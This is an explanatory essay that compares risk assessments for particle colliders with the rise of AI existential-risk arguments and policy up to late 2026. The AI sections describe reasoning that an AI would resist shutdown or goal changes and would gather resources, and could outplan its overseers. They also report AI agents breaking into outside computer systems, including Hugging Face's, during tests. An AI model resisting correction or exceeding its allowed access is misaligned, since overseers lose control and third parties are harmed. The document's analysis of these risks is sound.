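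This reasoning puts an upper limit on the risk. Let *p* be the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet. After *N* natural collisions on the Moon, the expected number of dangerous strangelets is *Np*. If *Np* were much more than 1, the Moon would almost certainly be gone, so *p* is probably not much more than 1/*N*. A collider that makes *n* collisions has a total risk of at most about *n*/*N*, or 2 × 10^−17 with the figures above.

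That would be a very strong bound if collisions on the Moon matched those at Brookhaven, but they differ in two important ways. First, two beams meet head-on at Brookhaven, so whatever they make may be almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and the debris can keep moving at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, before it could grow, and that alone might explain why the Moon has survived. Second, collisions between two nuclei as heavy as gold are too rare on the Moon to give a useful bound, so Busza and colleagues had to substitute iron for at least one of them.

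Dar and colleagues made the worst-case assumption that any strangelet would start at rest relative to the center of the collision. Under that assumption, the Moon's survival doesn't show that colliders are safe. But two cosmic rays of similar energy sometimes meet head-on in space, as beams do in a collider. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until it was swept up by a forming star, which it would convert into strange matter, probably with an explosion like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae every thousand years. Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were increasing that number by half, which limits the chance of producing such a strangelet to about 1 in 10^19 per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, the collider's risk is then at most 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

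This bound also depends on assumptions. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways they might fail. A strangelet that lasted for a few years, for example, would have time to start a disaster on Earth but would decay in space long before it reached a star. Or strangelets might become harmless when they absorbed hydrogen, the main thing they would meet in space, but keep growing when they absorbed the heavier nuclei in a laboratory wall. Kent did not claim that either was likely. But to rely on a bound of 2 in 100 million, the chance that any such assumption is wrong has to be about that small, and neither group had estimated that chance.

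The method works less well at higher energies, where natural collisions are rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin for heavy nuclei at the Large Hadron Collider was about 53,000 times smaller than for Brookhaven. That raises the limit from 2 in 100 million to roughly 1 in 1,000, and they suggested finding better limits. They added that the margin would improve by about 11 orders of magnitude under the assumption that collisions between iron nuclei make strangelets as readily as collisions between lead nuclei.

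### What the bounds allowed

Kent lists the two groups' bounds for ten years of running at Brookhaven. The last column of the table shows the most recent version of each bound multiplied by six billion, roughly the world's population at the time.

| Evidence | Assumption | First bound | Revised bound | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon (Busza and colleagues) | Iron hitting iron at lower energies is a fair test | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
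| Survival of the Moon | Iron hitting iron is a fair test, but only at Brookhaven's energies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Survival of the Moon | Only collisions with a nucleus about as heavy as gold count, but lower energies will do | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Rate of supernovae (Dar and colleagues) | A strangelet destroys the Earth quickly | 2 in 100 million | Not revised | 120 |
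| Brightness of stars (Dar and colleagues) | A strangelet may take up to a billion years | 2 in 1 million | Not revised | 12,000 |

People often cited the bound of 2 in 100 million as if it settled the matter. Kent points out that it is close to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which hardly anyone worries about. But a 2 in 100 million chance of killing all six billion people on Earth amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks it clear that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, perhaps through a radiation leak. He argues that gambling with everyone's life is at least as bad when the expected number of deaths is the same.

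Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. That objection would apply to a forecast, but Kent stresses that the bound is an upper limit, so the resulting 120 deaths are too. The supernova evidence is fully consistent with zero risk, which Kent takes current theory to imply. But someone who relies on the bound alone can't rule out a risk as large as the bound, so Kent asks whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were exactly that large. Dar and colleagues had called their bound "safe and stringent", but a risk that large would be unacceptable.

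They also wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". The 500 million comes from dividing 1 by the yearly bound of 2 in a billion. But if the yearly risk were that high, the expected number of disasters in 500 million years would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent. The bound supports only the weaker claim that the Earth would probably survive the early part of such a run.

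Busza and colleagues made a worse mistake. Their first version described bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent found this so odd that he suspected they were confused, and in a note added in 2015 he guessed how. If the collider were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about *e*^−10,000, or practically nothing. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster. But if the collider's risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon falls to one and the Moon's chance of surviving rises to 1/*e*, about 37 per cent, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size. At the 95 per cent confidence used for the ferry that had never sunk, the Moon bounds would be about three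 times weaker.

### The revised report and Kent's limits

After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues revised their report. Their improved calculations made the Moon bounds about ten times tighter, and they removed their reassuring descriptions of those bounds. They now said they were not trying to decide "what is an acceptable upper limit" on the probability of catastrophe, and accepted that some further pessimistic assumptions about strangelets would invalidate the bounds. They still considered the collider safe because they found the theoretical arguments compelling on their own.

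Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. He understood that the American government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to renew that approval or to tell journalists that the case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version. According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the laboratory later upgraded the collider and extended its program without a new safety assessment.

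Neither group had asked in advance how small the risk needed to be. Kent started from a British rule on nuclear waste, which he summarizes as allowing at most a 1 in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from a disaster that would kill six billion people gives a limit of about 10^−15 a year. Kent also calculated a limit that counts future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, then the end of the world would mean the loss of 10^17 lives. This is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10^−22 a year. Kent presented this second figure as controversial and the calculation behind it as crude. But even his first limit is two million times lower than the bound that Dar and colleagues had derived from supernovae.

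Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient rule, the asteroid test. It allows an artificial risk of extinction if that risk is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at around 1 in a billion a year. The supernova bound is about twice that, so it narrowly fails even this test. Kent also doubts that the test makes sense, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that nearly everyone now alive will die of natural causes within 120 years.

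The benefits of research are a better reason to question Kent's limits. Discoveries in basic physics occasionally prove extremely useful, and the chance that one will someday save a great many lives could easily exceed 10^−15. Kent concedes this but replies that this argument would defend the collider as a risk worth taking, while its supporters had told the public that the risk was negligible.

### Three arguments about black holes

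The safety case for black holes changed more than the one for strangelets. In 1999 Busza and colleagues needed only a short calculation. Matter forms a black hole when the ratio 2*GM*/*Rc*² reaches about 1, where *M* is its mass, *R* the size of the region containing it, *G* Newton's constant and *c* the speed of light. They assumed that all the energy of a collision between gold nuclei ended up in the smallest region they could justify, and the ratio was still only 10^−22. A related measure for the effects of quantum gravity came to 10^−34, and they called it "a pipe dream" to think that an accelerator might bring that measure near 1 in the foreseeable future.

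The assurance from the 1999 calculation lasted about two years. In 2001 the physicist Steven Giddings and a colleague argued that if space has extra hidden dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances, and the Large Hadron Collider might make a black hole every second. Two other physicists made similar predictions. The 1999 calculation had assumed three dimensions of space, as nearly anyone would have, so it offered no assurance about the new collider if there were more.

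CERN asked a panel to re-examine the question. Johnson recounts that its 2003 report accepted that black holes would appear if the new theories were right, but said that they would vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off energy, and that the smallest are the hottest and disappear fastest. The panel concluded that the black holes posed no "conceivable risk", so the safety case now depended on Hawking radiation. Most physicists accepted Hawking's result, but in 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped to establish it, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit this radiation "remains an open question". Unruh later said that critics of the collider had missed his point, because physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

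Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN then studied what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. Each would be so much smaller than an atom that it could pass through rock and hardly ever hit anything, so it would grow very slowly at first. If there are many hidden dimensions, it would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine. But if there is only one, Giddings and Mangano could not rule out a time as short as 300,000 years.

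Giddings and Mangano saw that the Earth's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions at such energies was not enough to prove colliders safe. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might go straight through the planet, while one made by two opposing beams might be slow enough to stay. The Moon's survival had not settled the question of strangelets for much the same reason.

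To show that CERN's Large Hadron Collider was safe, physicists needed to find objects dense enough to stop any fast-moving black holes that cosmic rays might create. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than the collider's. White dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, also often have strong magnetic fields, and the lighter ones might let a black hole escape. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If the collider could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have created similar ones in these stars, and the black holes would have destroyed the stars long before astronomers saw them. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Scientists outside the field, including Otto Rössler and Rainer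 Plaga, still disputed that the collider was safe, and opponents went to court, but CERN went ahead.

### Retreat or reinforcement

Johnson sees a "repeating pattern of retreat and refortification" in this history, in which physicists presented each argument as beyond doubt, quietly dropped it when someone found a weakness, and then presented the next one with the same conviction. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee described the same events as progress, saying that the work on white dwarfs added "further layers of safety".

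In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) criticized the collider's safety case as a whole, but they also read the 2008 safety paper as a set of layered arguments. The first is that several physical theories all imply that small black holes decay quickly. The second is that even if they don't, the Earth's survival is probably good evidence of safety. A stable black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass harmlessly through the Earth only if it quickly lost its electric charge, since matter would slow down a charged one. Current physics suggests that a black hole that can't evaporate can't lose its charge either. The argument from white dwarfs is needed only if the first two arguments fail.

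Johnson is right about the first change. Under the new theories, CERN could no longer claim that colliders had too little energy to make black holes, so it had to replace that argument with evaporation. The 2008 change instead added the argument from white dwarfs, which works whether or not black holes evaporate. Unruh had questioned the proof of evaporation but had given little reason to think that black holes don't evaporate. Scientists normally strengthen a case by adding a second, independent reason, and it would be unfair to count this against them.

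CERN did overstate its confidence, however. If black holes had posed no conceivable risk in 2003, there would have been little need for Giddings and Mangano's long paper in 2008. Johnson also shows that the claims grew stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found no risk of any significance. The official safety report that relied on their work said that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee said that the report excluded "any possibility" of danger. The safety report also cited the Earth's continued existence as evidence, although Giddings and Mangano had conceded that the Earth might not always trap such black holes.

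### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety argument can't include the chance that it is itself mistaken. Ord and colleagues express this with a standard rule of probability. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

A safety report can give only *P*(*X* given *A*), the probability of disaster if its reasoning is correct. Readers want *P*(*X*), the overall probability of disaster, which also depends on how likely the reasoning is to be wrong and how likely disaster would be in that case.

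Ord and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented numbers. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk. The total would be almost the same if the report had put the risk at zero.

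A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They count about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. The published version of Kent's critique mistakenly gave one of the Brookhaven bounds as twice its true value, and he corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson asked him about it.

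Arithmetic errors are the easiest mistakes to find. It is harder to notice that a model leaves out something important or that the theory behind it is wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth was losing heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His physics was good for its time, but he left out the heat supplied by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about, and checking his arithmetic again would not have revealed the omission.

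In 2005 Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case for colliders. Even if nature destroyed most planets, observers on the surviving ones would see an undamaged world, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10^−12 a year. This was reassuring, but the Brookhaven collider had by then been running for five years on a safety case that lacked the correction.

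Applying the formula to the Large Hadron Collider mainly shows how much the result depends on an unknown number, the chance of disaster if the safety argument has a serious error. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has such an error. Ord and colleagues calculated that the chance of disaster given an error would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and that the current safety report should not be the final word.

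Many physicists would put that chance far lower. Even if the argument about white dwarfs is wrong, a disaster would still require hidden dimensions of the right kind and a black hole that failed to evaporate and grew fast enough to matter. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in a thousand. Someone who puts the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a trillion then gets an overall probability of 10^−15, the same figure as the looser of Kent's two yearly limits. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand gets one in a million. The formula doesn't show which estimate is right, and few people can defend either very well.

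A second safety argument is worth having because the first may be flawed. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This is the best defense of CERN's decision not to rely on evaporation alone. But the flaws may not be independent. Kent notes that the bounds from the Moon and supernovae rest partly on theoretical assumptions about strangelets, so an error in the theory could undermine both kinds of argument.

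Ord and colleagues recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations independently, and that one team make the assessment while another looks for faults in it. Kent had looked for faults in Brookhaven's assessment in 2000, on his own initiative and after the laboratory had published its conclusions. He wanted future projects to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculated bounds on the actual risk, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. The Brookhaven committee had about two months for its assessment, and the collider was already being prepared for its first run.

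## From marginal concern to government business: AI

The physicists who defended the colliders could point to the Moon and the stars, where similar collisions had been happening for billions of years. No such evidence exists for AI, because nobody has observed a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. The argument that such a machine would be dangerous began as pure reasoning, and governments paid it very little attention for some seventy years. By late 2026, the president of the United States had signed an accord on the subject, and one of the companies building the most capable systems had delayed its next model.

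### The argument in three premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the reasoning in five steps, which reduce to three premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities in nearly every field, including the design of better AI systems.
2. The goals they pursue may differ from the ones people meant to give them.
3. If both of these happen, people may be unable to correct the systems or turn them off.

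Humanity could then lose control of its future for good, and might die out because a machine was busy with something else.

Since each premise contains the word "may", people can accept the logic and still disagree widely about the danger. Giving the premises probabilities of 80, 50 and 25 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, yields a 10 per cent chance of losing control, while 50, 20 and 5 per cent yield 0.5 per cent. Even the lower figure is 250,000 times the upper bound derived from supernovae on the risk from ten years of collisions at Brookhaven.

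The classic argument for the first premise comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the whole picture in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and complained that both hopeful and fearful forecasters treat it as a separate species. Their objection has weakened as a claim about AI's abilities, because AI systems have since overtaken people in one field after another, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect rapid improvement to continue. Their better point is that new abilities take time to affect the world.

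The second premise depends on how hard it is to say exactly what one wants. King Midas asked a god to make everything he touched turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. A hospital that told an AI system to shorten its waiting list might find that it had removed the sickest patients. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in a 2024 interview that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Today's chatbots lend her view some support, since they learn from human writing and seldom take a request as literally as the god took Midas's. But a system can understand a value without acting on it, just as a swindler can understand honesty.

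The argument for the third premise is that a system is less likely to achieve its goals if someone shuts it down or changes those goals, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and it keeps the argument from being a mere possibility argument of the kind that Hansson criticized. If most goals give a machine these reasons, it is more plausible that a powerful machine with unknown goals would destroy humanity than rescue it. Without instrumental convergence, the two outcomes might seem equally likely.

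Critics usually object that people would have many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer was simple: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Other critics have pointed out that an AI system would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the entire economy could run without them.

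Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these chances would come too late. A superintelligent system could, for instance, earn money on the financial markets or talk people into helping it. This reply is strong largely because of how superintelligence is defined, since a system that can outplan everyone can outplan whoever guards the switch. Real systems may be very good at some tasks and very bad at others, and people might well be able to stop those. Pinker's remedy doesn't require anyone to outwit a machine, but it does require everyone who could build one to refrain. Since 2023, much of the public argument has been about whether anybody could arrange that.

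### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing had considered the off switch long before Schmidt. In a BBC talk in May 1951, he said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In a Manchester lecture around the same time, he predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

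Neither Turing nor Good, who had worked with him on breaking German codes, asked anyone to stop AI research, which hardly existed at the time. In his 2000 essay, Joy listed both intelligent robots and grey goo as dangers, but the campaign groups that took up his warning concentrated on nanotechnology.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument more fully than any earlier work. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". Technology executives and some AI researchers read the book. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought many of these readers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and the group agreed on 23 principles. One was that systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. The biologists' main funder had soon adopted the rules they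 drew up at Asilomar, but no funder or government made the AI principles binding.

A White House report advised in October 2016 that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. This was a defensible judgment about priorities when the best AI systems could play board games and label photographs, but it shows how marginal the concern still was.

### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

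OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months a large part of the public had held a conversation with a machine. In an open letter published on March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused.

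Three years later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or attack computers to any serious extent, so studying their dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. That is partly unfair to the letter, which asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. But the biologists of 1974 had a more definite plan. They had named the experiments that worried them and promised a meeting to decide what to do next.

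That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with well-known scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement didn't commit signatories to any action, which must have made it easier to sign than a request to stop work.

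Critics noticed this at once. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that the industry leaders who had signed should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they didn't believe this, the threat was hardly as urgent as a pandemic or a nuclear war. A signatory could answer that a danger ten years away may need ten years of preparation. That answer justifies research and regulation, but it doesn't justify hurrying to build the systems.

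Governments responded faster than they had to any earlier warning about AI. Price noted that the subject soon reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

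Within about a year of the extinction statement, the warning had led to official study and promises of voluntary restraint, and the European Union's 2024 law added some binding duties. But nobody had stopped training a model, which was the pause letter's only request.

### Distraction and advertising

While officials were preparing for Bletchley, other critics argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms and made AI companies' products sound more powerful than they were. AI systems were already making biased decisions about people, spreading false information and producing fake pornography of real women.

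*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the June 2023 *Nature* editorial to which Price was replying, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete to develop it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued that this image allows a narrow group of executives and technologists to dominate the discussion. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

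Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI soared, growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach 25.2 billion dollars. But they argue that the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, so one need not have caused the other. They also doubt that legislators lost interest in present harms. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about fake images and similar abuses. Risto Uuk, one of the seven people who wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which gives him a stake in the answer, though anyone can check what Newsom signed. A single state is weak evidence, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that the two kinds of risk may compete for resources in some cases.

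In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the charge that talk of existential risk draws the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people either to a control group that read nothing or to read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

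If the distraction charge were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of reading about existential risk, in points | First measurement | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (first study) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
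| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the last row contains a sign of distraction. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many true null hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent level would produce three or four false positives on average. After they corrected for this, the probability of such a result arising by chance was 5.1 per cent, just above the usual cutoff. The drop did not appear in the third study, which was partly an attempt to repeat the earlier findings. Its results imply a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible but one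 as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading five alarming headlines. People seem able to worry about both kinds of harm at once.

The experiments can't show whether work on catastrophic risk displaces other work in a ministry with one AI unit or a foundation with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, raises this concern about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An official who spends a year preparing a summit on catastrophic risk can't spend that year on biased hiring software. Nobody appears to have measured this kind of displacement well, so it remains the strongest form of the charge that catastrophic risk is a distraction.

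The suspicion that these warnings are advertising is harder to test. A writer in Undark asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that executives sacrifice less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with present harms. A reputation for caution does have commercial value. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. But a company can profit from a true warning, as makers of smoke alarms do, and Turing gave a similar warning in 1951 when he had nothing to sell.

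### Paris and the call for a prohibition

Official interest had cooled by the time governments met in Paris in February 2025. The organizers had renamed the series from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and a few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

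Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed the change for the time being, arguing that limited resources should go to more urgent risks, but added that policymakers needed to understand the existential threat as systems approached human ability. This is a moderate form of the distraction argument, and it is reasonable as long as someone keeps monitoring the threat. The critics also seem to have had less to fear than they supposed, since governments dropped the subject after fifteen months without evidence that the danger was unreal.

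The campaigners responded by asking for more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the proposal that Tegmark defended against Ball, to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad agreement to go ahead. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but the new proposal had no time limit. It was also more precisely targeted, because it did not cover ordinary AI products. More than 100,000 people signed it, from the computer pioneer Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but no government adopted it.

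### Accords and accusations in 2026

The subject returned to the White House in autumn 2026, after several companies admitted that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies that train the most capable models agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor the models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board.

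The accord created no legal duties and left the companies to supervise themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the term now covered even the software behind a government website. Ten years earlier, the White House had advised that superintelligence should barely affect policy.

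Some executives wanted more than this. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei noted that agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

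Many people who believed AI was dangerous did not trust Anthropic, a company that warned of the danger. On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It alleges that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to court investors and employees. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the Center joined the coalition. But six days later, in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the Center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

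Several participants in the earlier disputes signed. Among them were Price, Tegmark and Sheldon Glashow, who had complained in 1999 that "unlikely" was not good enough for a collider. Pinker, who had thought the remedy was simply not to build the machine, also signed. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress, signed beside people who want AI research to stop. The signatories can hardly have agreed about how dangerous AI is, but they shared the view that a company should not profit from warning of a danger while bringing that danger about. Critics had put this dilemma to the industry in 2023.

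The share sale went ahead and raised more than 81 billion dollars. Anthropic had told prospective investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that Anthropic either believed it or was using it as a sales pitch. But it does show that a company's lawyers now thought it prudent to disclose a fear once confined to philosophers and a few computer scientists.

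### Six weeks in 2026 and seven months in 1974

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals match the intended ones. He added that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would also, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop more capable ones.

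Like Berg, an insider had halted its own work over a danger that had not yet caused a catastrophe, but the two halts had little else in common.

| | Moratorium of 1974 | Delay of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Biologists everywhere, at the request of eleven colleagues | One company, by its own decision |
| What stopped | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | The pretraining of one model |
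| Length | About seven months | At least six weeks |
| What continued | All other gene splicing | Anthropic's other research, and all work at its competitors |
| Main cost to those who stopped | Postponed experiments | Part of a lead over competitors |
| Who decided when to resume | An international meeting, by a vote | The company |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would give up half its lead. The biologists had been rivals too, and Cohen and Boyer had benefited when Berg's laboratory stopped alone in the winter of 1971. The general moratorium removed that problem, because a scientist who observed it lost no ground to others who did the same. Little money was at stake for the biologists. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method only in November 1974, when the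 moratorium was already in force.

The prospects for a joint halt in AI depend more on the rivalry between developers than on how few of them there are. Only a few organizations can build the most capable systems, and the leaders of most of the American ones sat at a single table in September. In 1974 the organizers had to rely on laboratories all over the world, many of which they had never heard of. But the biologists shared a funder and a profession, and they met in public to settle the terms. AI companies compete for customers and investors, the law restricts agreements between them, and Amodei puts their Chinese competitors only 6 to 12 months behind.

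Outsiders also have trouble telling what a company has given up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Evaluators inside the company could answer such questions more reliably than outsiders can.

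The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model gave a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because research continues while pretraining is on hold. In a simplified calculation, if the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the old one does, getting it six weeks late loses 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress.

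By the same model, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic repeated it for every new system, because it would interrupt the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are medians of very wide distributions.

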